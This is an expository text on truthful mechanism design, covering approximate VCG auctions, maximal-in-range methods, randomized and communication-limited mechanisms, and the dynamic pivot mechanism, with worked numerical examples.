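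Reports can be short when the organiser knows in advance that preferences are simple. A bidder who wants at most one of 30 flats reports only 30 numbers, and the owner of a network link reports only one.

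## Can a good approximation replace the best allocation?

Suppose A bids 10 for x and y together, B bids 9 for x, C bids 9 for y, and all three bid honestly. A simple method accepts the highest bid first and then any other bid that still fits. It gives both items to A for a welfare of 10, although giving x to B and y to C would have produced 18. Under the pivot formula, A pays 18 for items worth 10 and loses 8. If A had bid 8, the method would have chosen B and C, and A would have lost nothing.

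B can gain by lying too. If B bids 11, the method accepts B first and then C. B pays 10 − 9 = 1 for an item worth 9 and gains 8, compared with nothing for an honest bid.

With an approximate method, a participant can gain by lying at most the difference between the best welfare and the welfare the method finds, because Groves payments make each participant's utility rise and fall with total welfare. With pivot payments in an ordinary auction, that difference is also the most an honest bidder can lose. In the example, the difference is 18 − 10 = 8, which is both A's loss and B's gain. If a solver always gets within 5 of the best total, nobody can gain more than 5 by lying or lose more than 5 by being honest, though 5 may exceed a small bidder's whole profit.

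When each bidder wants a single bundle, Lehmann and colleagues repair the simple method with a different payment rule, which charges each winner the lowest bid that would still have won. A then pays 9 and gains 1, while B could win only by bidding above 10 and would then pay 10 for an item it values at 9. The rule works because raising a bid never turns a winner into a loser. It does not extend to bidders who want several different bundles, for whom VCG is the main general method.

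### Which methods keep bidders honest

A method's range is the set of allocations it can return. In *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, Nisan and Ronen call a method maximal-in-range if it always returns the best allocation in its range. Such a method keeps VCG truthful, because the mechanism is then ordinary VCG with a shorter list of outcomes.

Nisan and Ronen prove that, in an auction where bidders may hold any values for bundles, VCG payments make honesty a dominant strategy only if the allocation method is maximal-in-range, except perhaps when two allocations have exactly the same total value. The simple method is not maximal-in-range. It gives x to B and y to C when A bids 8, so that allocation is in its range, but when A bids 10 it chooses an allocation with a lower total value.

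One bidder acting alone may be unable to bring about the better allocation, so it isn't obvious that every such failure gives someone a reason to lie. The proof therefore changes the reports one bidder at a time. Suppose the method returns a poor allocation when the bidders' values are v, but a better allocation y for some other reports w. Let z be the same as v, except that each bidder places an enormous value on any bundle that includes what y gives them.

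- Start from w and switch the bidders' reports to z one by one. The method must keep returning y. If it returned something else after a switch, either a bidder with the new values would gain by giving the old report, or a bidder with the old values would gain by giving the new one.
- Then switch the reports from z to v one by one. At every step, y is the best allocation in the range, and the bidder who has just switched could still obtain it by reporting z. If honesty is best, the method must return y after the honest report too.

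At the end, the reports are v and the method returns y, which contradicts the assumption that it returned something worse.

Shortening the list of outcomes can deny a bidder an item that no one else wants. This happens when the organiser leaves out an allocation and each bidder wants exactly the bundle that allocation would have given them. Nisan and Ronen conclude that every truthful auction with VCG payments has this flaw unless it always finds the best allocation.

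The consequences are worse when the aim is to minimise costs. In the earlier network, the cheapest route from X to Y runs through P and Q and costs 6. Suppose a method instead returns X–P–Y, which costs 7. Under Groves payments, the utility of the owner of P–Y rises as the total cost falls, so the owner would gain by claiming a cost of 1,000 instead of 5 if that made the method find the cheapest route. A truthful mechanism must therefore still miss the cheapest route after that claim. The same argument then applies to the owner of X–Q.

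So if both links really cost 1,000, the method must return a route that costs more than 1,000, even though one costs 6. Nisan and Ronen prove that, for a wide class of such problems, a truthful mechanism with VCG payments either always finds the cheapest solution or sometimes returns one arbitrarily far from it. The cheapest route is easy to compute, but the class also includes harder problems, such as choosing the links that carry a broadcast to many places.

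### Letting bidders correct the outcome

With VCG payments, a participant's only reason to lie is to help the method find a better outcome. Nisan and Ronen therefore propose a second-chance mechanism, which lets participants offer this help openly. Each participant reports its values and may add an appeal, a program that takes everyone's reports and returns other numbers to feed into the method. The organiser runs the method once on the original reports and once on the numbers from each appeal, compares the results using the original reports, keeps the best one and charges Groves payments.

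In the opening example, B can honestly report 9 and submit an appeal that replaces this bid with 11. The method returns A when given the real reports, and B and C when given the appeal. Under the real reports, A is worth 10 and B and C together are worth 18, so the organiser chooses B and C.

An appeal is also safer for a bidder than a false bid. Suppose a fourth bidder offers 10.5 for x. If B falsely bids 11, B wins and pays 10.5 for an item worth 9 to B. If B appeals instead, the organiser sees that giving x to the fourth bidder is worth more and ignores the appeal.

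Honesty is not a dominant strategy here, because a participant with unlimited computing power might still find a useful lie. Nisan and Ronen use a weaker standard, feasible dominance, which requires only that the participant knows of no situation in which another action would be better. A participant who knows of a useful lie can use the appeal to test it. This argument holds for participants who study only the method itself, provided that the organiser allows the appeals enough computing time. A participant who could predict the others' appeals might still lie to influence them. Nisan and Ronen had not tested the mechanism with real participants when they published it.

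They also remove the losses. The organiser runs the method once more for each participant, with that participant's report set to zero, and adds the results to the list of candidates. Each participant's payment then uses the total that the method found without them. An honest participant's utility is the chosen total minus that figure, which cannot be negative because the chosen outcome is at least as good as every candidate. In the opening example, the run without A finds B and C, so the organiser reaches 18 even without an appeal. B and C each pay 1, and A pays nothing.

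### Selling in fewer ways

The simplest maximal-in-range method sells everything as one bundle to the highest bidder. A wins again in the opening example but pays only 9, the most anyone else would give for it. The 18 no longer affects A's payment because the organiser ruled out separate sales in advance.

With n bidders and m items, the bundle sale achieves at least 1/min(n, m) of the best welfare. The best allocation has at most min(n, m) winners, so at least one of them accounts for at least that fraction of the welfare, and that bidder values the whole bundle at least as highly as the items they won. With two items the guarantee is one half, and A's 10 is 56% of the best welfare of 18.

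A longer list of outcomes gives a better approximation when the bidders' values are subadditive, meaning that two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. The organiser can then consider two kinds of allocation, giving everything to one bidder or giving each bidder at most one item. Finding the best allocation of the second kind is the assignment problem, which is easy to solve.

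Suppose there are 100 items, and call a winner in the best allocation large if they get at least 10 of them. There are at most 10 large winners. If together they hold at least half the total value, one of them holds at least a twentieth of it, and giving that bidder every item achieves at least that much. Otherwise the small winners hold more than half. Each has at most nine items, so their most valuable item is worth at least a ninth of their bundle, and giving each of them only that item achieves more than an eighteenth of the total. The method therefore reaches at least a twentieth of the best welfare, whereas a bundle sale to 100 or more bidders guarantees only a hundredth. With m items, the guaranteed fraction is 1/(2√m).

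When values are not subadditive, the organiser can group the items into chunks and sell the chunks whole. Suppose items a, b, c and d are grouped into the chunks ab and cd. If Ben wants only a and Cleo wants only b, one of them must go without. With the chunks ac and bd, both could win. Qiu and Weinberg (2024), in *Settling the Communication Complexity of VCG-based Mechanisms for all Approximation Guarantees*, therefore let the organiser consider many groupings at once. Each bidder receives one or more chunks from a single grouping. With enough groupings, for any small set of important items, at least one grouping puts each of them in a different chunk, so the organiser can give each item to the right bidder.

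An earlier method that used a single grouping guaranteed roughly √(log m)/m of the best welfare. Using many groupings raises this to roughly (log m)/m. Qiu and Weinberg prove that no maximal-in-range method can do much better without an exponentially long exchange of messages with the bidders.

### Limiting the number of providers

Gerding and colleagues apply the same idea to execution-contingent VCG, which pays providers according to how the work turned out. The customer caps the number of providers in a plan and chooses the best plan within that cap. The customer must set the cap before seeing any reports, because if the cap depended on them, a provider might gain by lying to change it.

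In the earlier two-provider example, where the task is worth 10, a cap of one means the customer uses provider 1 alone, and expected welfare is 4 instead of 4.3. Provider 1 receives 10 − 3 = 7 if it succeeds and pays 3 if it fails. After its own costs, it gains 1 on average but loses 8 when it fails, so the cap does not remove the losses that come with payment by result. Honesty is also still best only if the others are honest.

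The customer now expects to keep 3, up from 2.7, even though total welfare has fallen. Provider 1's marginal contribution is smaller because no plan can include a back-up, and provider 2 earns nothing. In some of Gerding and colleagues' simulations, the customer also did slightly better with a low cap than with the best plan.

The cap makes the search much shorter. With 100 providers and a cap of two, there are 9,900 ordered pairs to compare. With a cap of five, there are about 9 billion orderings, but branch and bound can skip most of them. Gerding and colleagues needed 2.8 seconds on average to find the plan and all the payments for 100 providers with a cap of five. With a cap of seven, the average rose to just over four minutes. With 400 providers and a cap of five, it took 58 seconds.

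The test markets had 10, 25, 50 or 100 providers, whose costs and speeds were drawn at random. A critical task was worth four times as much as an ordinary one and had a deadline a quarter as long.

| Task | Most providers allowed | Share of the best welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 86–92% |
| Ordinary | 2 | 97–100% |
| Critical | 3 | 80–93% |
| Critical | 4 | 88–99% |
| Critical | 5 | 93–99% |
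| Critical | 7 | 97% or more |

The lower figures generally come from the larger markets, where a plan without a cap can include more good providers. Only the results for markets with 10 providers can be compared with the true best plan. For the others, Gerding and colleagues used a fast method that had reached 99.88% of the best welfare in earlier tests. Stein and colleagues, who later studied the same mechanism, describe the loss from the cap as typically below 10%.

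The cap affects the customer even less. For a critical task with 50 providers and a cap of four, welfare was 91% of the best, but the customer kept 99% of what it would have kept without a cap.

None of this holds in the worst case. Suppose 300 providers cost nothing, but each has only a 1% chance of success. Using all of them succeeds 95% of the time, while using only five succeeds 4.9% of the time. Gerding and colleagues prove that, for any cap on the number of providers, the result can be arbitrarily bad in some market. They argue that such markets are unrealistic because providers usually cost something, so each extra one adds less to the plan's value than the one before.

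### From shares to chances

In 2005, Ron Lavi and Chaitanya Swamy published a more general method that turns many approximation algorithms into mechanisms in which honest reporting gives each participant the best result, averaged over the mechanism's random choices.

Suppose Ana wants items x and y, Ben wants y and z, and Cleo wants x and z. They value these bundles at 12, 10 and 8, respectively. Any two bundles share an item, so only one person can win, and the highest possible welfare is 12.

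1. **Solve the fractional problem.** The organiser lets bids win in part, as a solver does at first, and counts half a bundle at half its value. The best solution gives each person half of their bundle, for a total of 15. This solution is exact, so VCG payments for the shares keep everyone honest. Ana pays 10 − 9 = 1, Ben pays 12 − 10 = 2 and Cleo pays 12 − 11 = 1.
2. **Scale it down.** For these three bundles, the fractional total is never more than 1.5 times the best total with whole bundles, whatever the values are. The organiser divides all shares and payments by 1.5. Each person now has a third of a bundle, and the payments are 2/3, 4/3 and 2/3. Everyone's utility has shrunk in the same proportion for every report, so honesty is still best.
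3. **Convert the shares into a lottery.** The organiser draws one winner, and each person has a one-in-three chance. A third of a bundle and a one-in-three chance of the whole bundle are worth the same on average.
4. **Charge only the winner.** To keep the average payments the same, Ana pays 2 if she wins, Ben pays 4 and Cleo pays 2.

| Bidder | Value of bundle | Payment for half | Chance of winning | Price if drawn | Gain if drawn |
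|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | 1 | 1/3 | 2 | 10 |
| Ben | 10 | 2 | 1/3 | 4 | 6 |
| Cleo | 8 | 1 | 1/3 | 2 | 6 |

The expected welfare is 10, or 83% of the best. It can never fall below two-thirds of the best, because the organiser starts with a total at least as high as the best one and divides it by 1.5.

In larger auctions, the third step is the difficult one. The organiser needs an approximation method that always comes within a known factor of the fractional total. The organiser runs this method repeatedly with different values to find whole allocations, then mixes them in proportions that give each bidder exactly the scaled share. For bidders with arbitrary values, the factor is about √m, which is roughly the best that fast methods can guarantee even when incentives are ignored.

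The organiser must scale down every time, even when the fractional solution does not split any bundle. If Ana's value were 20 and the others' were 6 and 4, the fractional solution would give her the whole bundle, but she would still win only two times out of three, and otherwise nobody would win. If the organiser skipped scaling in such cases, Ana could gain by lying. Suppose her value is 17 and the others' are 10 and 8. If she reports honestly, the bidders get half shares and her average gain after scaling is 5. If she claimed 19, she would get the whole bundle for certain, pay 10 and gain 7.

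Honesty is best only for bidders who care about their average gain. In the first example, an honest Ana has a one-in-three chance of gaining 10. If she claims 20, she has a two-in-three chance of winning at a price of 10, for a gain of 2. Her average gain falls from 3.33 to 1.33, but a very cautious Ana might prefer the better odds. The protection against losses holds in every draw, not just on average, because an honest bidder never pays more than the bundle is worth to her.

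*Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation* (2026) also replaces shares of items with chances of getting them, but outside auctions, to divide goods fairly without payments. If two lotteries give each person the same average share of each item, and honesty is best under every draw of one lottery, then honesty is best on average under the other. A designer can therefore replace a lottery that sometimes produces unfair divisions with one that never does. This works only if a bundle is worth the sum of its items' values. Lavi and Swamy avoid this requirement by giving bidders shares of whole bundles.

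### How close a truthful method can get

Researchers measure an approximation by the factor by which it can fall short, so a factor of 4 means welfare is always at least a quarter of the best possible. They often count the messages bidders must send instead of computing time, and ask what a mechanism can achieve if that number grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of items.

Dobzinski and Nisan proved an early limit for bidders with submodular values, meaning that an extra item never becomes worth more to a bidder as they get more items. They showed that no maximal-in-range method can guarantee these bidders a factor better than about the sixth root of m, which is 10 for a million items. The best method known at the time had a factor of about √m, or 1,000. Qiu and Weinberg closed most of this gap by raising the limit to √m/log m and lowering the achievable factor to √(m/log m).

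Their proof starts from the fact that a short list of allocations cannot suit every possible group of bidders. A list that works well for all of them must contain every way of dividing some fairly large set of items among some of the bidders. Finding the best of these divisions takes an exponential number of messages.

For some problems, no fast deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee a good approximation, whether or not it is maximal-in-range. In 2008, Papadimitriou, Schapira and Singer proved this for a town that can carry out a fixed number of projects from a long list, where everyone shares the results and residents' values are submodular. If the residents are honest, choosing the projects one at a time, always taking the one that adds the most value, guarantees about 63% of the best welfare. No fast deterministic mechanism that keeps them honest can guarantee much more than 1/√m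 of the best welfare, where m is the number of projects on the list. With 10,000 projects, that is about 1%.

It took longer to find a gap of this kind in auctions. Assadi, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2020), in *Separating the Communication Complexity of Truthful and Non-Truthful Combinatorial Auctions*, found the first one, for two bidders with values of a type called XOS. Such a bidder values a bundle at its highest total under any of several price lists. For example, if one list prices a flat at 5 and a garage at 1, and another prices them at 3 and 4, the pair is worth 7, the flat alone 5 and the garage alone 4. A method that ignores incentives can reach three-quarters of the best welfare with few messages, but a truthful mechanism needs exponentially many to reach more than about 74.6%.

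The gap is small, but the argument covers every truthful mechanism. A truthful mechanism in effect offers each bidder a menu with a price for every bundle, and these prices depend only on the other bidder's report. Assadi and colleagues build on earlier work by Dobzinski and use this fact to show that a good truthful mechanism for two bidders would also give a good method in which both bidders send a single message at the same time. They then prove that no such method exists.

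That argument works only for two bidders. In *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions*, Ron, Thomas and colleagues (2024) found a larger gap for three bidders, each of whom either has subadditive values or wants a single bundle. Methods that ignore incentives can guarantee half the best welfare, while a deterministic truthful mechanism needs exponentially many messages to guarantee 36.6% of it.

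### Gaps that closed in 2026

Randomization helps a great deal when bidders' values are subadditive or XOS. The most successful mechanisms post a price for each item and let bidders, arriving one by one, take their favourite bundle from what is left. Bidders cannot affect the prices they face, so they gain nothing by lying, and nobody takes a loss because anyone can decline to buy.

In the earlier example, Ida, Karl and Nora value flat x at 9, 8 and 4 and flat y at 6, 3 and 4. Now x costs 5 and y costs 3, and people choose in turn, buying only if they gain. If Karl comes first and Ida second, Karl takes x and Ida takes y, which is the best allocation, worth 14. If Ida comes first, she takes x because she gains 4 from it and only 3 from y, and Nora takes y, for a total of 13. Over all six possible orders, the average is 12.83, or 92% of the best.

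The hard part is choosing good prices without knowing the values. For XOS bidders, the approximation factor fell from √m in 2005 to the square of log log m in 2021. *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples* (Rubinstein and Singla, 2026) lowered it to log log m, settling a question raised with the 2021 result. The mechanism visits the bidders in random order and chooses at random between pricing items separately and setting one price for all the items together. It is universally truthful, meaning that honesty is each bidder's best strategy for every random draw.

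Rubinstein and Singla also study sellers who have a few past examples of bidders' values. Their prices aim to sell each item about half the time. A single item shows why this works. If it sells with probability one half at price p, the seller expects to receive p/2. Each buyer finds the item still available at least half the time, so the buyers together expect at least half of what they would gain if each could buy at p. These two amounts add up to at least half of the average highest value among the buyers. With many items and XOS bidders, Rubinstein and Singla get arbitrarily close to this one-half guarantee, and the number of examples they need grows only like log log m.

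For subadditive bidders, the best approximation factor for a truthful mechanism is still the cube of log log m, according to *Efficient Algorithms for Online Subadditive Combinatorial Allocations* (2026). The table compares the main guarantees, ignoring constant multipliers for factors that grow with m. The figures in brackets are for a million items, with logarithms to base 2.

| Bidders' values | Ignoring incentives | Deterministic and truthful | Truthful with random choices |
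|---|---|---|---|
| Any | √m (1,000) | m/log m (50,000) | √m (1,000) |
| Subadditive | 2 | √(m/log m) (224) | (log log m)³ (80) |
| XOS | 1.58 | √(m/log m) (224) | log log m (4.3) |

These factors describe growth with the number of items, so they can mislead for auctions of realistic size. With 1,000 items and subadditive valuations, √(m/log m) is about 10 and (log log m)³ is about 36, so the method with the better guarantee for very large m may be the worse choice.

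Another question settled in 2026 concerns the difference between dominant-strategy and ex-post honesty. When full reports are too long, the organiser has to question bidders in several rounds, and a bidder can then react to the others' earlier answers. Suppose the organiser asks Ana which of two items she prefers and then asks Ben for his bids. If Ben plans to bid very high for whichever item Ana names, she does better to name the one she likes less. Honesty can therefore be Ana's best choice when Ben is honest (ex-post honesty) without being her best choice whatever Ben does (dominant-strategy honesty).

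Qiu (2026), in *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited*, proved that this distinction can greatly affect the quality of the allocation. Under gross substitutes, VCG finds the best allocation with few messages, and honesty is best if the others are honest. But if a deterministic mechanism makes honesty a dominant strategy, never pays bidders and protects them from losses, its allocation must fall short of the best by a factor that grows at least like the seventh root of m/log m. For arbitrary values, the factor is m/log m, and Qiu and Weinberg's grouping method achieves it.

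When there are two bidders with submodular values, giving each item to one of them at random guarantees half the best welfare. No truthful mechanism with few messages was known to do better until Qiu reached 61.8%. Qiu's mechanism gives away some items at random and sells the rest in simultaneous second-price auctions, in which the winner of an item may decline to buy it. The auctions do well when an item's value depends little on what else the bidder gets, and the random allocation does well when it depends a lot.

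When the aim of scheduling is to finish all the jobs as early as possible, VCG can do badly because it minimises the total working time instead. Suppose 10 machines have 10 jobs to do, and each job takes 1 hour on the first machine and 1.01 hours on any other. VCG gives all the jobs to the first machine, which takes 10 hours, although giving each machine one job would finish them all in 1.01 hours. According to *Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling* (2026), VCG's schedule for n machines can take up to n times as long as the best one.

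Nisan and Ronen conjectured that no deterministic truthful mechanism can do better, and the survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) dates the proof to 2023. Random choices can only roughly halve the factor. *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling* (2026) proves that any mechanism that is truthful on average has a factor of at least (n + 1)/2, which known mechanisms nearly match. The best earlier lower bound for randomised mechanisms in general was below 2 for any number of machines.

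The largest remaining gap concerns deterministic auctions for bidders with arbitrary values. Qiu lists four properties, any one of which prevents a mechanism from achieving a factor better than about m/log m: dominant-strategy honesty, a maximal-in-range method, fast computation, and questions limited to the value of one bundle at a time. Nobody has found a comparable limit for mechanisms that have none of these properties and make honesty best only if the others are honest. For a million items, the best factor such a mechanism can achieve could be between about 1,000 and 50,000.

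## What does dynamic VCG guarantee when information arrives over time?

A dynamic version of VCG can choose the best plan and keep participants honest even as they learn more about their values. At every point, staying is on average at least as good for them as leaving. But an honest participant can end with a loss if what they learn turns out badly.

Most of the mechanisms described so far collect all reports before making any decisions. This is not enough when an organiser allots a facility repeatedly and users learn its value to them only by using it. The best plan then depends on information that nobody has at the start, so participants have to report again as they learn.

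### A payment for each period

*The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) extends the pivot payment to settings where participants' information can change from one period to the next and the chosen outcome can affect how it changes. In every period, participants report their current information, the mechanism chooses an outcome, and the participants pay. Everyone discounts the future by the same factor δ, so with δ = 0.9, a gain of 10 in the next period counts as 9 today.

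Let θ stand for everyone's current information. The social value W(θ) is the highest expected welfare from now on, with later periods discounted, and W₋ᵢ(θ) is the same figure without participant i. The difference, Mᵢ(θ) = W(θ) − W₋ᵢ(θ), is i's marginal contribution. The mechanism aims to give i exactly this amount from every period onwards. In the current period, i should therefore receive the part that later periods will not provide:

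mᵢ(θ) = Mᵢ(θ) − δ·E[Mᵢ(θ′)]

Here θ′ is the information in the next period, and E stands for the average over what it might be. Bergemann and Välimäki call mᵢ the flow marginal contribution. The payment is i's value for the chosen outcome a* in this period, minus mᵢ. Written out in full, it is

pᵢ = [V₋ᵢ(b*) − V₋ᵢ(a*)] + δ·[W₋ᵢ after b* − W₋ᵢ after a*]

where b* is the outcome that would be best for the others without i, and V₋ᵢ is the others' total value in this period. The first bracket is the harm that i does to the others now, as in the ordinary pivot payment. The second is the harm that today's choice does to their future.

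To show that honesty is best, it is enough to rule out a single lie followed by honest reports, because a series of lies can pay only if some single lie does. Suppose the others are honest and i lies in this period. Adding i's value, minus the payment, to i's discounted marginal contribution from the next period on gives

[everyone's value now + δ·(the best total from the next period on)] − W₋ᵢ(θ)

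As in the proof for ordinary VCG, i cannot change the last term, and the mechanism maximises the rest if i is honest.

Reporting honestly is therefore each participant's best choice whatever the others currently know, provided the others report honestly too. Bergemann and Välimäki call this guarantee periodic ex-post incentive compatibility. The guarantee is only "periodic" because a participant may later learn something that makes them wish they had reported differently.

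The guarantee about staying also applies period by period. Bergemann and Välimäki compare a participant's payoff from staying with what they would get if they left and the others followed the plan that was best for the remaining group.

### Three jobs and one machine

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each have one job for a machine that can do one job per period. The finished jobs are worth 10, 6 and 2 to them, and the discount factor is 0.9. The best plan is to do the jobs in order of value, from highest to lowest, for a total of 10 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.81 × 2 = 17.02.

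Ana's turn delays Ben and Cleo by one period each. This reduces the value of Ben's turn from 6 to 5.4 and Cleo's from 1.8 to 1.62, so Ana pays 0.6 + 0.18 = 0.78. In the next period, Ben's turn delays only Cleo, which reduces the value of her turn from 2 to 1.8, so he pays 0.2. Cleo delays nobody and pays nothing.

| User | Best total without the user | Marginal contribution | Payment | Gain when the job is done | Gain discounted to the start |
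|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7.80 | 9.22 | 0.78 | 9.22 | 9.22 |
| Ben | 11.80 | 5.22 | 0.20 | 5.80 | 5.22 |
| Cleo | 15.40 | 1.62 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.62 |

If the machine could do only one job ever, Ana would pay 6, because Ben would lose his chance altogether, whereas here he only has to wait.

Ana would be as happy to pay 0.78 now as about 0.87 in the next period. But once the machine has done her job, she has no reason to come back and pay. Bergemann and Välimäki therefore add a condition called efficient exit, under which a participant who can no longer affect any decision neither pays nor receives anything. They prove that the dynamic pivot mechanism is the only one that always follows the best plan, meets this condition and gives both periodic guarantees. The proof assumes that participants' preferences can vary widely, so that, for instance, any participant might care about a single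 outcome in the current period and about nothing afterwards.

The machine's owner could instead hold an ordinary ascending auction in every period. In the second period, Cleo would bid up to 0.20 against Ben, which is what she gains by going one period earlier. In the first period, Ben would bid up to 0.78 against Ana, because he expects to win the next auction at 0.20. The prices therefore equal the pivot payments.

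Bergemann and Välimäki show that repeated auctions no longer work if someone has more than one job. Suppose Ana has a job worth 10 in every period, and Ben has a single job worth 6. The best plan always serves Ana, for a discounted total of 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100. In repeated auctions, Ben would bid up to 6 every time, so Ana would gain 4 per period, or 40 in total. If she lets Ben win once, she has the machine to herself from the next period on and gains 90, so she lets him go first and welfare falls to 96. Under the pivot mechanism, she pays only 0.60 per period, the value Ben loses by waiting another period. She gains 94, and the machine always serves her.

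### A newcomer who can still lose

Ana, Ben and Cleo know their values from the start, so a single round of reports is enough to find the best order. Suppose instead that a rival values using a facility at 6 per period, while a newcomer's value is either 10 or 0 per period, with equal probability. The newcomer learns which it is by using the facility once. With a discount factor of 0.9, using the facility in every period would be worth a total of 60 to the rival.

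The newcomer expects a value of only 5 from the first use, but a trial is still worthwhile. If the value turns out to be 10, the newcomer keeps the facility, and if it turns out to be 0, the rival takes over. Expected welfare is

5 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60) = 77

compared with 60 without a trial. The newcomer's use costs the rival 6 in each period, so the newcomer pays 6 per period.

| Newcomer's value | Chance | Gain in the first period | Later gains, discounted | Total |
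|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| Average | | −1 | 18 | 17 |

The average of 17 is the newcomer's marginal contribution, 77 − 60. The newcomer loses 6 half the time, but the participation guarantee still holds in every period because it applies only to payoffs from that period onward. Before the trial, taking part is worth 17 on average. After a bad trial, the newcomer has already paid the 6 and owes nothing more, so staying and leaving are equally good.

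The organiser could avoid this loss by making the trial free and charging the newcomer an extra 13.33 in the second period if they stay. The average payment would be the same, because 0.9 × 0.5 × 13.33 = 6, and the newcomer would end with either 34 or 0. But a free trial would also attract someone with only a 1% chance of valuing the facility at 10. If that chance is q, a trial changes expected welfare by 46q − 6, which is positive only when q is above about 13%.

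The charge of 6 at the start solves this problem, because 46q − 6 is also what the newcomer expects to gain. If the organiser adjusted the later charge to the reported chance, the newcomer could lower that charge by exaggerating the chance, as Ida could with her cable. The organiser can therefore remove the loss only if it knows the chance or gives up something else. Mechanisms that forbid losses over a whole sequence of rounds give up something else.

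### Other ways to pay participants

The dynamic pivot mechanism belongs to a family of mechanisms whose payments resemble the Groves payments. In this family, each participant's total utility is W(θ) minus an amount that depends only on the others' information (Yoon 2020, *The uniqueness of dynamic Groves mechanisms on restricted domains*). The pivot mechanism sets this amount to W₋ᵢ(θ). *Dynamic mechanism design* (Yoon 2021) proves that, if participants may have any preferences, only mechanisms in this family can both always follow the best plan and make honesty periodic ex-post incentive compatible.

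The simplest choice is to subtract nothing. Cavallo, Parkes and Singh (2006), in *Optimal Coordinated Planning Amongst Self-Interested Agents with Private State*, call this mechanism Sequential-Groves. In every period, the organiser pays each participant the value that the others get. A newcomer whose value is 0 gains nothing from the trial but then receives 6 in every later period, a discounted total of 54. Nobody wants to leave, but the organiser pays out 77 on average, as much as the facility is worth to both users together. The total grows with more participants, because the organiser pays the whole welfare once for each participant beyond the first.

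Cavallo and colleagues also propose Sequential-VCG, which recovers money by charging each participant an amount that the organiser calculates from everyone's situation at the start. The charge equals the value the others could expect without that participant. According to Bergemann and Välimäki, participants are then willing to join at the start but may want to leave later.

Suppose Ida values a facility at 5 per period, and Karl's value will turn out to be either 12 or 0 per period, with equal chances. Without Ida, Karl expects 6 per period, so one mechanism charges her 6 every period and pays her whatever value Karl gets. If Karl's value is 12, he uses the facility and Ida receives 12 − 6 = 6 per period. If it is 0, Ida uses the facility and gets 5 − 6 = −1 per period, so she would rather leave. The dynamic pivot mechanism instead bases her payment on Karl's actual value, so she pays nothing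 when he doesn't want the facility. Her average gain is 2.5 per period under either mechanism.

In *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, Athey and Segal (2013) construct the balanced team mechanism, which needs no outside money. Each participant receives the change that their latest report makes to the others' expected future welfare, and the others pay this amount.

After the newcomer's trial but before the next report, the rival can expect 0.5 × 60 = 30 from then on. If the newcomer reports a value of 10, the rival's expectation falls to 0, so the newcomer pays the rival 30. If the newcomer reports 0, the rival's expectation rises to 60, and the rival pays the newcomer 30. A newcomer with a value of 10 therefore gets 100 − 30 = 70 by being honest and 30 by lying, while one with a value of 0 gets 30 by being honest and −30 by lying. The payment averages zero whatever the rival does, so the rival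 has no reason to lie to change it.

The table shows discounted totals for the three mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Newcomer if the value is 10 | Newcomer if the value is 0 | Rival's average | Organiser's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic pivot | 40 | −6 | 27 | 33 |
| Sequential-Groves | 100 | 54 | 77 | −77 |
| Balanced team | 73 | 27 | 27 | 0 |

The balanced team mechanism does well here because neither user has private information at the start. In general, though, honesty is best only on average over the others' private information, because payments depend on what the others expect as well as what they report. Participants may also refuse to take part. Bergemann and Välimäki note that Athey and Segal secure participation only when participants are patient enough and their values keep changing, so that their situation at the start matters little in the long run.

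### Repeated trade

In Bergemann and Välimäki's model, the organiser never needs a subsidy, because the remaining participants keep all their options when one leaves. Repeated trade still needs a subsidy, as a single trade does.

Yoon studies a seller who has one perishable item to sell to the same buyer in each of two periods. Each trader's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and neither discounts the future. As in a single trade, the pivot payments give each trader the whole gain from trade, so the organiser loses an average of 1/6 per period, or 1/3 in total.

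Suppose each trader draws a new value in the second period. Neither knows that value at the start, and each expects to gain 1/6 from the second period. The organiser can therefore charge each of them a participation fee of 1/6, which covers the whole deficit. Even a seller whose current value is 1, and who cannot trade in the first period, is willing to pay it. But about two times in three, the second period brings this seller a gain of less than 1/6, and the seller ends with a loss.

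If the traders' values stay the same in both periods, the fee no longer works. A seller with a value of 1 knows that no trade will happen and would refuse to pay any fee. The organiser cannot tell which sellers have that value, so charging one would drive some traders away, and the deficit of 1/3 remains.

Fees are easier to collect when trade lasts more periods. Yoon considers traders whose values are either 0 or 1 and stay the same from one period to the next with probability α. If trade continues forever, fees can cover the deficit when the discount factor δ is at least 1/(3 − 2α).

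| Chance that a value stays the same | Lowest discount factor at which fees cover the deficit |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 1 | None below 1 |

With only two possible values, a fixed price would balance the budget without fees, as in the earlier single trade, but the formula shows how patience makes up for values that change slowly. Yoon proves that fees can cover the deficit for any finite list of possible values if traders are patient enough, their values can eventually move from any level to any other, and the changes do not follow a fixed cycle.

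These conditions conflict with the wide range of preferences that Bergemann and Välimäki assume when they prove that their mechanism is unique. Their assumption allows a trader to reach a state in which no trade will ever be worthwhile again. A trader in that state would pay no fee, and Yoon proves that the budget then cannot balance.

### Planning for every possible future

The organiser has to solve a dynamic programme, a calculation that finds the best choice for every combination of information that could arise. To set payments, the organiser must solve another one for each participant, with that participant left out. If six users can each be in one of 10 situations, the main programme covers a million combinations and each of the six payment programmes covers 100,000. With 12 users, the main programme alone covers a trillion.

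The problem is much easier if a user's information changes only when that user has the facility. Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after slot machines whose payouts a gambler can learn only by playing. The organiser can then calculate a number, called the Gittins index, for each situation a user might be in, using only that user's information. The best plan gives the facility to the user whose current index is highest. Twelve users with 10 situations each need only 120 indices.

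The index is the highest average value per period that the organiser can get from a user by choosing when to stop, discounting later periods in both the total value and the number of periods. The organiser should stop after the newcomer's first use if the value is 0. The expected total value is then 5 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 = 50, and the expected number of periods is 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 5.5. The index is 50 ÷ 5.5, or about 9.09, so the organiser should try the newcomer before any rival whose known value is lower than that.

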